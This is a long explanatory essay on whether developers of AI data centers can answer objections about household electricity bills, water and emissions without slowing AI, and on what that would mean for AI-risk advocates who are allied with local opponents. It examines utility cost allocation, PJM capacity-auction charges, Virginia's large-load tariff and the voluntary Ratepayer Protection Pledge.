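# Whether climate and electricity-bill objections to AI data centers can be met without slowing AI

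## The objections, the remedies and the argument that links them

A data center is a building or cluster of buildings full of computers that people elsewhere use over a network. Ordinary data centers store files, stream films and run bank accounts. An AI data center mostly holds graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do huge numbers of calculations at once. AI companies use it for training, which produces a new model, and for inference, which runs a finished model to answer people's requests. The largest sites, called hyperscale data centers, usually draw tens to thousands of megawatts. A major technology company either builds such a site or is its customer.

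Many Americans oppose AI data centers because of electricity bills, water, emissions or noise. A much smaller group, AI-risk advocates, wants to slow or regulate AI development because advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including humans losing control of it. Some of these advocates see the larger group as allies. But if developers can cheaply address the complaints about bills and water and keep building, the two groups may have no clear reason to work together.

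### Power, heat and water

A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and measures how fast electricity flows to a customer. A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is the amount of electricity a 1,000-watt heater uses in an hour. Power plants and wires have to be big enough to deliver the megawatts customers draw, while a household's meter counts the kilowatt-hours it uses. A utility is the company or public body that delivers electricity in a territory and bills for it. A ratepayer is any customer who pays the utility's regulated rates, which here mostly means households and small businesses. A grid operator runs the high-voltage network across a region and keeps supply equal to demand from moment to moment.

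AI data centers need so much power because they pack in many chips and run them hard. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, which the operator has to remove or the chips fail. GPUs use about 40% of an AI data center's power, according to *AI energy use*, a data collection from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. The rest goes to other server parts, networking, cooling and power conversion losses. Fortune (2026) explained in August that many facilities cool by evaporation. Water carries heat away as it turns to vapour, so the site needs a continual supply.

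Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI data centers had a combined capacity of about 30,000 MW by the end of 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. The record size for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, data centers of all kinds use about 4% of US electricity but 26% of Virginia's, so the national average is a poor guide to their share in the places where people are fighting over them.

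### A reference campus

A hypothetical site makes these quantities easier to handle. Call it the reference campus, and let it draw 1,000 MW around the clock:

1,000 MW × 8,760 hours = 8,760,000 MWh a year, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), which is 8.76 billion kWh.

The average US residential customer used 863 kWh of electricity a month in 2024, or 10,356 kWh a year, according to the federal Energy Information Administration's *2024 Average Monthly Bill*. At that rate, the campus would use as much electricity as about 846,000 households. That is nearly a fifth more than all the homes in New Mexico, which together used about 7.35 TWh in 2024, according to the same table.

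The constant 1,000 MW load is a simplification, because real sites take years to reach full load and their power use fluctuates. But the size is realistic. OpenAI announced a site of that capacity in the United Arab Emirates in 2025, and Epoch AI projects that Stargate, the company's data center programme, will pass 9,000 MW by 2029.

The same table shows that the average household paid 16.48 cents per kWh in 2024, for a monthly bill of about $142. A new data center doesn't change how much electricity a family living far from it uses, so it could raise the family's bill only by raising the price. Each extra cent per kWh adds $8.63 to the average household's monthly bill.

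### Who decides

Several bodies share control over whether a data center gets built. The developer usually needs permission to use the land from a planning commission, a zoning board or an elected council. The developer also needs electricity, which in most cases comes from a utility at rates and on contract terms that a state utility commission reviews. The grid operator studies whether the regional network can carry the new load and plans new high-voltage lines. According to Heatmap, an energy news site, grid operators must themselves deal with federal regulators, the utility commission of each state they touch and local authorities. Governors and legislatures can change the terms for all these bodies, and Congress could in principle override them all.

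Local bodies have the most direct power to block data centers, but that power has limits. The Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026), a lawyers' guide, argues that a permanent local ban would almost certainly fail in court because it excludes a lawful use of land. Councils therefore use moratoriums, which temporarily halt the approval or construction of data centers while the councils write rules. The law varies by state, however, and voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban in June 2026 despite the legal risk. A board ruling on an individual developer's permit also needs evidence on the record, because a court can overturn a refusal based on speculation or neighbours' unsupported complaints.

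On November 23, 2026, the city council of Aurora, Colorado, paused new data center applications across much of the city until the end of September 2027, or until it adopts permanent rules. According to OUT FRONT Magazine's *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback*, the mayor announced that evening that Vantage Data Centers had abandoned a 500 MW project in the city, half the size of the reference campus. Residents then learned that Microsoft had filed an application for a different site hours before the pause took effect.

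This division of powers complicates any bargain. A resident who fears a higher electricity bill will probably go to the planning meeting, because that is where the building is discussed. But the planning commission doesn't set electricity rates, and the state commission that sets them doesn't decide where the building goes. A developer may therefore have a good answer to the objection but be unable to make a binding promise to the residents at that meeting.

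By late 2026 the dispute had reached all these levels. Lansing (2026), in *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?*, cites a tracker that counted 28 local measures, from regulations to moratoriums, by December 2025 and nearly 600 a year later. Voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers by November 4, and 46 of the results favoured tighter controls, according to figures from the election site Ballotpedia cited in Greenwood (2026), *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*. New York had a one-year statewide moratorium on permits for the largest facilities. Its legislature had also passed a bill with further restrictions, which was on its way to the governor in early December, according to Dalban (2026), *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*. In Texas, the governor had ordered regulators in August to freeze approvals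 for data centers seeking grid connections until the state finished an audit (Truth on the Market, *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, 2026). Brookings, a Washington think tank, judged that a bill in Congress for a national moratorium, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, had gained little traction.

### The parties

Households worried about bills are the broadest group, and most of them have no particular site in mind, whereas neighbours object to a specific project. In September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents, to oppose a billion-dollar project reportedly meant for Meta. More than a hundred spoke, and the meeting ran past two in the morning. Almost two-thirds of the speakers brought up water, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop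 the AI industry*, a newsletter report on the different groups that want to restrain AI. One speaker objected to having the complex there at all, saying it would destroy the area's rural nature.

Climate and environmental groups bring organisation and broader aims to the opposition. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the civil-rights organisation NAACP had backed a coalition of 500 groups against unrestricted construction. The environmental group Food & Water Watch campaigns for moratoriums at every level of government. Opponents differ in what they want, however. Teirstein and Yoder, in *America's data center backlash is bipartisan*, count more than 800 groups in 49 states and describe a series of separate fights, where even people at the same meeting have come for different reasons. They also cite a finding that Republican officials tend to raise concerns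 about tax breaks and strain on the grid, and Democrats about environmental effects.

The other side consists of developers, including technology companies such as Microsoft, which build data centers for themselves, and specialists such as Vantage. Their trade association, the Data Center Coalition, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a moratorium would risk "rationing access to digital services" and harm American competitiveness. Developers have also begun to offer concessions, which are payments or changes that answer an objection while letting them keep building. The best known is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026, in which technology companies promised the White House that they would pay for the electricity they use.

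Concessions can win over conditional opponents, who would accept a data center if the developer met stated conditions, but not unconditional opponents, who would oppose it whatever the developer offered. The same coalition or family can include both, and people at a public hearing have reasons to sound more unconditional than they are.

AI-risk advocates are few. Understanding AI describes a March 2026 protest in San Francisco as the largest AI safety protest in US history. It drew 200 people, compared with about 25 at earlier ones.

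### Why AI-risk advocates care about computing capacity

Their interest in the buildings is indirect. Developers of the most capable models have made much of their progress so far by training with more computing power ("compute"), which at that scale requires chips, land and a great deal of electricity in one place. Limiting construction might therefore slow the models' improvement. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, an essay critical of the idea, describes it as regulating buildings to constrain compute, and constraining compute to pause advances in AI capabilities.

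Large data centers are useful to AI-risk advocates even if nobody blocks their construction. Andy Masley, a writer who worries about advanced AI but has spent much of his time rebutting claims about data centers' water use, estimates that frontier training happens at perhaps a dozen campuses. He thinks this is lucky, because buildings that large and hot are easy for regulators to find and therefore possible to inspect. He doubts that local opposition slows the dangerous part of AI at all, because he thinks blocked projects are mostly for inference and mostly move elsewhere.

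AI-risk advocates differ from the other opponents of data centers in that they object to what the computers may produce. A developer could eliminate all added costs to household bills and all use of cooling water without addressing their objection.

### The argument in five claims

Different writers hold different pieces of the argument that concessions will break up the alliance. Understanding AI observes that local activists often have narrow goals and may lose interest in AI once they have stopped a project nearby, and that AI-risk advocates need allies if they want a mass movement. Masley argues that the backlash is mostly about data centers and only a little about AI. If one adds the developers' promise to pay their own way, the pieces fit into a chain:

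1. Each main objection has a remedy. Contracts can protect other customers' bills, developers can fund new generation and buy clean power, and engineers can cool chips without evaporating water.
2. The remedies cost developers little money or time, so AI development goes on at nearly the same pace.
3. Opponents will accept the remedies and stop opposing.
4. The alliance between those opponents and AI-risk advocates then dissolves, because the opponents have what they wanted.
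5. AI-risk advocates are left without allies.

The conclusion depends on all five claims. If each had an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it were true, the chance that all five were true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The 80% is only an illustration, and in practice most of these claims will be true to a degree, or true for water and false for bills. Still, a person can find every claim plausible and have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

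Each later claim could fail even if the earlier ones hold. For example, the developer of the reference campus might be able to protect everyone else's bills by building a power plant, but have to wait three extra years for the equipment. In that case, the first claim would hold but the second would fail. AI-risk advocates would get a delay because of other people's complaint about electricity prices, even though nobody had blocked the project. Axios' *Local opposition creates roadblocks for AI boom* raised a milder version of this, noting that such requirements could increase both the cost of compute and the time to construction.

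Even if the remedies are cheap and quick, opponents may refuse them because they don't believe companies will keep their promises. Microsoft has pledged not to pass its costs on to other customers, but Understanding AI reports that many voters remain unconvinced by such pledges. Opponents may also refuse because nobody has offered a remedy for what bothers them most. A better cooling system, for example, would not satisfy the speaker in Howell Township who wanted to keep the area rural.

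Even if opponents accept, the fourth claim can still be wrong. A commenter on the Asterisk essay argued that the Sanders bill introduces people worried about the environment or their jobs to the idea of AI risk, in a setting where someone takes their own concern seriously. Some people who get involved over their electricity bills might stay involved because of AI risk. It is also possible that there isn't much of an alliance to dissolve. Understanding AI found opponents of the industry who dismiss talk of extinction as corporate hype, and AI safety advocates who think the complaints about water are greatly exaggerated.

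Even a complete break would not establish the fifth claim, since possible allies besides data center opponents include unions worried about jobs and parents worried about chatbots. By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had also signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

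The chain also has a gap in the opposite direction, because the alliance between AI-risk advocates and data center opponents could collapse even if the first three claims were all false. Concessions from developers are only one of the things that can split a coalition. Alex Beauchamp of Food & Water Watch, who worked on the campaign that won New York's ban on fracking in 2014, told Teirstein and Yoder that many Republicans had also been angry about fracking at first, before the issue slowly became partisan.

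## How data centers raise other customers' bills, and how that can be prevented

Higher electricity bills have a more detailed remedy than any other objection to data centers. State commissions have long decided which customers pay for which costs, and they have recently begun to approve special terms for data centers. In *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates*, Beer, Chan and colleagues (2026) count at least 38 large-load tariffs (separate rates and contract terms for very large customers) since 2018, 30 of them from 2025 or 2026. Beer and colleagues work for the consultancy E3, and the Data Center Coalition, the developers' trade association, paid for their report and reviewed it before publication, so it makes sense to check their conclusions against other evidence.

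### How a new customer changes everyone else's bill

A regulated utility adds up the cost of serving its territory: fuel, staff, repairs, and the yearly cost of its plants and wires, including a profit for investors. The state commission reviews the total and sets rates to recover it. *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, a blog post from the University of Pennsylvania's Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, says that when a utility builds a plant or a line, it normally spreads the cost across all its ratepayers. Households, shops and factories pay different rates, which should reflect the costs each class causes.

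A large new customer adds costs, but it also pays bills. What happens to everyone else depends on the difference:

change in other customers' total bill = cost the new customer adds − revenue the new customer pays

A data center raises other customers' bills if it adds more to the utility's costs than to its revenue, and lowers them if it adds less. Bills can fall because much of a utility's cost is fixed, since it has to maintain roughly the same network even if it sells less power. A data center running day and night may therefore pay for all the costs it adds and also contribute to fixed costs that other customers would otherwise cover alone.

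Data centers can raise household bills when a utility builds plants and wires for them but charges everyone. A utility can easily bill a data center for a substation that nobody else uses, but shared transmission lines are harder to bill because federal regulators oversee one part of the rate and state commissions another, and possibly neither traces the cost back to the customer that caused it. Beer and colleagues report that the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reviewed 2024 planning documents from seven states and found 130 local transmission projects tied to data centers, at a cost of about $4.36 billion. The documents described only six of the projects as free of cost to other customers. Data centers may have paid for part of the others through contracts that the documents don't show, so $4.36 billion is the most that other customers could be paying for the projects.

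Data centers can also raise bills through a capacity market, an auction in which a grid operator buys promises that power plants will be available in a future year. All the winning plants get the same price. If data centers push that price up, buyers pay more for every megawatt, including those that households would have needed anyway.

Stranded costs are the unpaid costs of equipment that a utility built for a customer who left or never arrived. The Brookings commentary *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that up to half of the large data centers in the 2026 pipeline might never be built.

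### What has happened to rates so far

Until recently, electricity prices mostly fell where demand grew. Researchers at the federal Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compared US states between 2019 and 2024 and found, according to the American Public Power Association, that inflation-adjusted prices fell in the states where demand grew fastest and generally rose where it shrank. A regression that held other factors constant supported the same conclusion. *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026), a later set of slides from the laboratory and the Brattle Group, reports that the pattern also seemed to hold in states with many data centers.

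These prices are averages across households, businesses and factories, so a falling state average doesn't necessarily mean that household bills are falling. Suppose a state sells 30 TWh to households at 16 cents per kWh and 30 TWh to industry at 8 cents, for an average of 12 cents. If data centers then buy another 20 TWh at 8 cents, the average falls to 11 cents, although nobody's rate has changed. This effect can't explain the whole finding, because Beer and colleagues report that residential prices also fell in North Dakota, New Mexico and Nebraska as business demand grew.

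The researchers also explained why the pattern might not last. New supply was fairly cheap in those years, and most of the growth in costs came from wires, so extra sales helped cover network costs that utilities already had. If new supply becomes expensive, the same sales can raise prices, and the researchers said this may be happening on the mid-Atlantic grid.

Studies of individual data centers give mixed results. An Amazon-funded study by E3 compared what Amazon paid four utilities with their added cost of serving its sites. The payments met or exceeded that cost everywhere, with an average surplus of $3.4 million per site. E3 projected a surplus of up to $6.1 million for a 100 MW site in 2030. However, the projections leave out the sites' effect on market prices, because E3 did not model how the sites would change the wider balance of supply and demand.

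In a 2026 Georgia Institute of Technology working paper that Beer and colleagues review, Yue and Zeng compared counties before and after their first data center with counties that had none. In counties where the comparison was cleanest, electricity prices rose by about 5% overall and 3.6% for households. The median data center in the sample was only 10 MW, a hundredth of the size of the reference campus. Developers may also have chosen counties that were already growing, which would make the data centers' effect look larger than it was.

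Beer and colleagues conclude that no quantitative study has found other customers subsidising data centers in the past. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025) is one of the documents that seems to conflict with this. It set rates for Dominion, the utility that serves most of the world's largest cluster of data centers. Dominion had estimated the return from each class of customer, meaning the profit it contributed relative to the investment needed to serve it. The return from its largest round-the-clock users, mainly data centers, was 6.28% in 2024, the lowest of any class except outdoor lighting. On transmission alone, it was 3.01%. The return from customers who would remain in their old rate class was 20.75% overall.

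These estimates don't prove a subsidy, because they depend on one method of dividing costs and Virginia sets its transmission rates by another. An earlier E3 study for the state legislature's audit commission found no significant shift of costs to households. But the newer figures suggest that the largest users were paying less than their share, and state regulators took them seriously enough to order Dominion to propose other ways of dividing the costs.

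Forecasts for the next few years look worse than the historical record. In *Rising current*, a report from the consultancy ICF, Batra, Harris and colleagues (2025) project that residential rates will rise by 15% to 40% between 2025 and 2030. This range covers increases from all causes, including inflation, at four utilities in New York, Michigan, California and Maryland. People often quote it in arguments about data centers, and Klaus and MacCarthy present it as what will happen if states don't adopt new tariffs. Inflation of 2.5% a year would raise prices by 13% over five years, so the low end of the range is close to no real increase. The high end is a serious increase. Pew Charitable Trusts' *With US Electricity Demand Set to Skyrocket, the Call for Solutions Accelerates* (2025) gives the example of DTE Energy in Michigan, where ICF expects rates to rise from just over 20 cents per kWh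 to nearly 30.

Beer and colleagues also use Michigan, but as an example of data centers reducing bills. They cite an expectation that recently approved data center contracts will lower residential costs by 8%. These forecasts needn't conflict, because the 8% is presumably relative to what people would have paid without the contracts. Customers whose bills rise by a third may still be unhappy, even if their bills would otherwise have risen more.

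### The mid-Atlantic capacity auctions

PJM Interconnection runs the grid in all or parts of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and the District of Columbia. It serves 67 million people, according to Power Magazine. PJM normally buys capacity three years ahead, and an independent company, Monitoring Analytics, watches the market for it and estimates how much data centers add to the cost.

The prices below come from *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), which is on New Jersey's state website. The dollar totals are the market monitor's, which the trade publication Utility Dive reported after the 2026/27, 2027/28 and most recent auctions. The 2025/26 figures were calculated by subtraction from the multi-year totals.

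| Year of delivery | Price per MW per day | Total charges | Amount due to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | – | – |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |

The monitor attributes to data centers $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total over four auctions. Not all of that total reaches customers' bills, because some utilities get power from their own plants or through separate contracts, and Power Magazine notes that the auction price doesn't affect the cost of that power.

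For a household whose utility buys everything at auction, the effect can still be large. If the household draws 2.5 kilowatts when regional demand is highest, the jump from $28.92 to $269.92 would cost it about $18 a month (0.0025 MW × $241 × 30.4 days). Beer and colleagues attributed about half of that jump to growth in demand, mostly from data centers, and the other half to changes such as plant retirements and new market rules. On their estimate, the growth in demand would cost this household about $9 a month. An industry-funded consultancy and the market monitor therefore agree that data centers had a big effect, though they measure it differently and the monitor's estimate for that year is higher.

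Ratepayers are also paying for data centers that don't exist yet. PJM buys capacity for the demand it forecasts, and the monitor linked $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for 2027/28 to data centers not yet built, according to Utility Dive. Some of these may never open, but if a town blocks one, its residents can't recover what PJM has already committed them to pay for power plants to supply it.

So far, high prices have attracted little of the new generating capacity that should bring them back down. Power Magazine reports that only about 525 MW of new or upgraded capacity was accepted in the latest auction, about half of what the reference campus would draw. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the shortage to a surge in data center demand, together with supply-chain delays, plant retirements and a slow transition to a new system for connecting generators.

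### Virginia's tariff, clause by clause

In the same order, the Virginia State Corporation Commission created a rate class called GS-5, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to customers with a demand of at least 25 MW on one site and a load factor (average demand divided by peak demand) of at least 75%. A steel mill that runs only during the day would probably not qualify. The separate class lets the commission see what it costs to serve these customers and change their rates without changing anyone else's.

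Customers who sign up from 2027 must accept a 14-year contract. They can take up to four of those years to reach full demand, building up by at least 20% a year. The long term matters because utilities recover the cost of plants and wires over decades, and a customer free to leave after two years could do so with most of that cost unpaid.

The contract includes minimum-take charges, which the customer owes whether or not it uses the power. A GS-5 customer must pay for at least 85% of its contracted demand for both distribution (local wires) and transmission (long-distance wires), and at least 60% for generation. One reason to set a lower figure for generation is that a power plant can serve other customers if the data center closes, whereas a line built to the data center probably can't. The minimums continue if the customer keeps taking power after the 14 years.

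If a customer shuts down or defaults early, it owes an exit fee equal to the minimum charges for the rest of the contract, less the charges for any capacity that another customer takes over. With three years' notice, a customer can cut its contracted demand by 20% at no cost, and by another 30% if someone else takes on that capacity.

A company that owes an exit fee may not have the money, so the contract also requires collateral of $1.5 million per MW, which the utility can keep if the customer doesn't pay. Customers with good credit can reduce the collateral by up to 70%, and the utility releases a fourteenth of it each year.

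The order has gaps. Customers who were with Dominion before 2016 don't have to pay the minimum charges, and some others are exempt from the generation minimum. The commission also excluded PJM capacity costs from the generation minimum. Most importantly, the order changed the contract but mostly postponed deciding how to divide generation costs between data centers and everyone else. A 14-year contract with strong minimums doesn't protect households if the rate itself is too low. Clean Virginia's *State Corporation Commission Approves Dominion Rate Hike, Punts on Data Center Costs* (2025), a press release from an advocacy group, criticised the commission for leaving that decision to Dominion's 2027 rate case.

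Ohio collects more of the money up front. According to Klaus and MacCarthy, its commission makes large new customers pay in advance and cover everything the utility spends on building for them. Households can't be left with the bill for a line the data center has already paid for. But Ohio's utilities buy power in the market rather than build their own plants, so this does little about the price of generation.

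### The reference campus and a household's bill

Suppose a utility builds power plants and wires for the reference campus. Its other customers use 40 TWh a year, and a typical household uses 1,000 kWh a month and pays $149.92, Dominion's charge for that amount in July 2025. The other numbers are round assumptions. The existing plants and wires cost $2 billion a year, or 5 cents for each kWh that the other customers use. For the campus, the utility spends $4 billion on plants and $1 billion on wires. At 12% a year for financing, depreciation, taxes and upkeep, that costs $480 million and $120 million a year, or $600 million in total. The example leaves out fuel because the campus pays for the fuel it uses, and the utility stops buying that fuel if the campus closes.

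If the utility shares the costs evenly, every customer pays the same rate for plants and wires:

($2,000 million + $600 million) ÷ 48.76 TWh = 5.33 cents per kWh

The campus then pays $467 million of the $600 million in costs it added, and other customers pay the remaining $133 million. The household's bill rises by $3.32, to $153.24. If the new plants and wires had cost less than 5 cents per kWh the campus used, the same sharing would have lowered the household's bill. This is how growth in demand could lower prices when new supply was cheap and raise them when it became expensive.

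A tariff that charges the campus the full $600 million returns the household's monthly bill to $149.92. The other cases depend on what happens if the campus uses less power than it contracted for, or closes at the end of year five. Each $40 million a year that other customers pay adds $1 to the household's monthly bill.

| What happens | Left to other customers, per year | Household's monthly bill |
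|---|---|---|
| No campus | $0 | $149.92 |
| Campus shares costs at the average rate | $133 million | $153.24 |
| Campus pays its full cost | $0 | $149.92 |
| Campus runs at half load, no minimum charge | $300 million | $157.42 |
| Campus runs at half load, Virginia's minimums | $210 million | $155.17 |
| Campus closes after year five and pays nothing | $600 million | $164.92 |
| Campus closes, owner pays the exit fee | $210 million | $155.17 |
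| Campus closes, owner is bankrupt, full collateral | $493 million | $162.24 |
| Campus closes, owner is bankrupt, collateral reduced by 70% | $568 million | $164.12 |

Under Virginia's minimums, the campus owes at least $390 million a year (60% of $480 million plus 85% of $120 million), even if it uses nothing. If it closes after year five, nine years remain, so the exit fee is about $3.5 billion. The collateral starts at $1.5 billion but has fallen to $964 million by then, little more than a quarter of the fee. Spreading that collateral over the nine years reduces the household's increase from $15.00 a month to $12.32.

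On these assumptions, the exit fee provides most of the protection for other customers, and it works only if the data center's owner can pay it. Microsoft probably could. A developer that borrowed heavily to build a single campus for a single AI company is less likely to be able to, although it should also find it harder to get the 70% reduction in collateral.

The example probably overstates the loss from one closure, since a utility with other data centers waiting could sell them the spare capacity. But if AI companies all cut back at once, there may be no data centers waiting, and many owners may be in trouble. Regulators could ask for more collateral, but that would make every project more expensive to finance. Beer and colleagues also point out that strict terms can limit the benefits other customers might get from sharing the system with a data center. The surplus E3 projected for Amazon,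 scaled up to the campus, would be $61 million. If it came every year and the utility passed it on, it would cut this household's bill by about $1.50 a month, far less than the $15 increase if the campus closes and pays nothing.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI announced the pledge at the White House on March 4, 2026. The White House's *Data centers pay their way. Ratepayers pay theirs* gives the text, which contains five commitments. Signatories promise to build, bring or buy new power supply for their data centers and to pay its full cost. They promise to pay for all the grid upgrades their sites require, and to negotiate separate rates that they will pay whether or not they use the power. They also promise to hire and train local people, and to help the grid in emergencies, including by making their backup generators available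 where possible.

The promises about grid upgrades and unused power closely resemble what Virginia had already put in its tariff. The promise to supply new power goes further and could affect capacity prices a great deal if companies keep it.

Some companies had made their own promises. Earlier in the year, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had announced a five-part plan, "Building Community-First AI Infrastructure". Klaus and MacCarthy report that all the companies that signed the pledge have since publicly repeated their commitment to protect ratepayers. Beer and colleagues report that other companies have dealt directly with utilities to fund infrastructure and community programmes.

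President Trump widened the pledge on July 23. Boak and Daly (2026), in the Associated Press report *Trump promises cheaper power from data centers*, counted 23 governors, all Republicans, and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities and 27 data center developers. The White House says on its pledge page that more than 300 organisations have joined and that they account for about 80% of the power that American homes and businesses receive. Trump also promised that household bills would fall, but the pledge does not require that. A company could keep all five commitments while bills rose because of gas prices, storm damage or wildfire protection.

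### Whether anyone can enforce it

The pledge is voluntary and nonbinding. Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard Law School's Electricity Law Initiative, argues that it "does nothing to help consumers" because neither the White House nor technology companies control electricity rates. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy quotes him and adds that states with stricter terms risk losing data centers and their tax revenue to states with looser ones.

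The White House replies that the people who buy, sell and regulate electricity have now all signed the pledge. The four groups it lists are governors, technology companies, utilities and data center developers. The commissions that set rates are not listed separately, and a governor's signature doesn't oblige a commission to rule in a particular way. A household whose utility broke the pledge would have no contract to enforce.

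States can write the promises into tariffs, as Klaus and MacCarthy urge. A tariff binds the customers it covers, and a utility can collect what they owe. Virginia's commission approved its tariff terms more than three months before the pledge existed, so a state can do this without the pledge. Klaus and MacCarthy, whose institution receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, think the pledge helps by making it politically safer to support ratepayer protections while also supporting AI.

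That benefit depends on companies accepting the laws when states propose them. In California, a lawyer for the Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, told Boak and Daly that companies that had signed the pledge were opposing a bill that would require them to keep it. Companies can object to a badly written bill in good faith, but if they generally oppose laws that would make the pledge binding, it is worth much less than it appears.

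By mid-2026, states had adopted various parts of the pledge:

- Florida enacted a law in May that, according to Governor Ron DeSantis, would stop utilities passing data centers' energy costs on to households and small businesses.
- Texas requires large users to pay up front for their connections, but lawmakers rejected separate tariffs for them.
- Georgia's legislature failed to pass a ban on charging regular customers for data centers' electricity, though state regulators have strengthened contract terms and minimum bills.
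- California enacted a law in 2025 that tells its commission to assess whether data centers shift costs to others, without requiring protections.
- Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, announced standards in June under which developers would bear the full cost of new generation for their sites. He wanted the legislature to make an existing tax exemption for data centers depend on meeting them.

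Pennsylvania's approach partly addresses the worry about competition between states. Its tax exemption could be worth more than $517 million a year by 2030–31, so a developer would have something to lose by refusing the terms.

Congress was also considering several bills. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced one to shield ratepayers from data centers' costs. Senator Adam Schiff had introduced another that would give faster grid connections to large users that met similar conditions. In the House, Kathy Castor and Gabe Evans introduced the Ratepayer Protection Act in June. By late July, the House Energy and Commerce Committee had approved a bipartisan bill requiring data centers to pay for grid upgrades. Committee approval is an early step, and even a federal law would leave much of the detail to state commissions.

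### What a retail tariff cannot reach

Even if a state makes the reference campus pay for every wire that serves it and every megawatt of capacity it uses, households can still pay more through the capacity market. The last auction's total cost and price imply that PJM bought about 138,000 MW, so each $1 increase in the daily price per megawatt costs buyers about $50 million a year. If the campus pushed up the price, it would pay less than 1% of the increase, because it uses only 1,000 MW. Other customers would pay the rest, and the utility's accounts would not show it as a cost of serving the campus.

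Extra demand also raises the price for all buyers in the market for energy itself, because it brings more expensive plants into use. According to Beer and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that data centers could add 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points to annual US inflation by 2030 through wholesale power prices. The economists assumed that regulators would do nothing new to shield other customers.

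This problem is worst in regions like PJM's. A state commission has more control over who pays for new supply where a single utility owns the power plants and charges for them at cost, as in Georgia. Within PJM, a data center in Virginia can also raise a household's bill in Ohio, and Ohio's commission has no say over Virginia's tariff.

Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that data center companies cannot keep their pledge in PJM under its current rules. He wants them to contract for their own power plants. For those that can't, PJM would buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts. Data centers would pay for the expensive new supply, and uncertain forecasts of their demand would no longer affect what households pay. The price for everyone else should fall, although the charges from past auctions would remain.

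States can't make this change alone, because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves the rules of regional power markets. In 2026 FERC ordered PJM and five other grid operators to defend or revise, within 60 days, their rules for connecting large users, but the order was meant mainly to help data centers connect. After the latest auction, PJM's board was preparing to propose to FERC a one-time extra auction in September. PJM staff proposed buying about 6,800 MW, the amount by which the regular auction had fallen short. The extra auction would help with the shortage of power plants, but it would protect households only if FERC also approved rules that charged the cost to data centers.

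## Self-funded generation and flexible demand

PJM's market monitor wants data center companies to contract for their own power plants, and the companies that signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge promised something similar. If the reference campus adds 1,000 MW of demand and its developer also adds 1,000 MW of dependable supply, households no longer have to compete with the campus for capacity. The developer needs less supply if the campus draws less power in the few hours a year when the grid is close to its limit.

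### On site or elsewhere, connected or not

A developer can build a power plant on its own site and stay off the grid, build one there and also connect to the grid, or pay for a new plant elsewhere.

An off-grid campus has the least effect on other people's electricity bills. The utility spends nothing on it, so it has no costs to pass on, and the campus doesn't raise prices in capacity auctions. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) describes two gas-powered campuses of this kind in West Texas, a 7,600 MW site for Amazon and one of about 2,000 MW that Microsoft is developing with Chevron.

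Reliability is the main weakness of an off-grid campus. If the reference campus ran on 250 MW gas units, four would be enough as long as none broke down, but it would need six to keep running with one under repair and another failing. E3 (2026), the consultancy that studied Amazon's sites, expects an efficient new gas plant to cost about $2,500 per kilowatt by around 2030, so the two spare units would raise the price from $2.5 billion to $3.75 billion. Customers on a grid share their spare plants with millions of others. The campus's spare units also can't send power to the grid in an emergency.

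A campus with its own plant and a grid connection avoids much of that expense, because the grid is its backup. The effect on household bills depends on what the utility has promised. If the campus has a firm right to 1,000 MW, the utility needs enough plants and wires to supply that much when the campus's own plant fails, even if that rarely happens. A campus that paid only for the kilowatt-hours it took would leave nearly all of that cost to others. Under non-firm service, the grid operator can refuse to supply the campus when power is short, so the utility has much less to build. In December 2025 the federal regulator, FERC, told PJM to offer four kinds of service to customers supplying data centers beside power plants. According to the Mondaq legal briefing *The Future Of Data Center Power*, these include ordinary firm service, with the usual share of network costs, and interim non-firm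 service, for sites still waiting for a full connection.

Whichever arrangement the developer chooses, it protects households only if the plant is new. When an existing plant sends power to a data center, PJM's other customers lose that power unless someone replaces it. Latitude Media reports that Amazon spent more than a year seeking a direct connection to the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which already supplied the grid.

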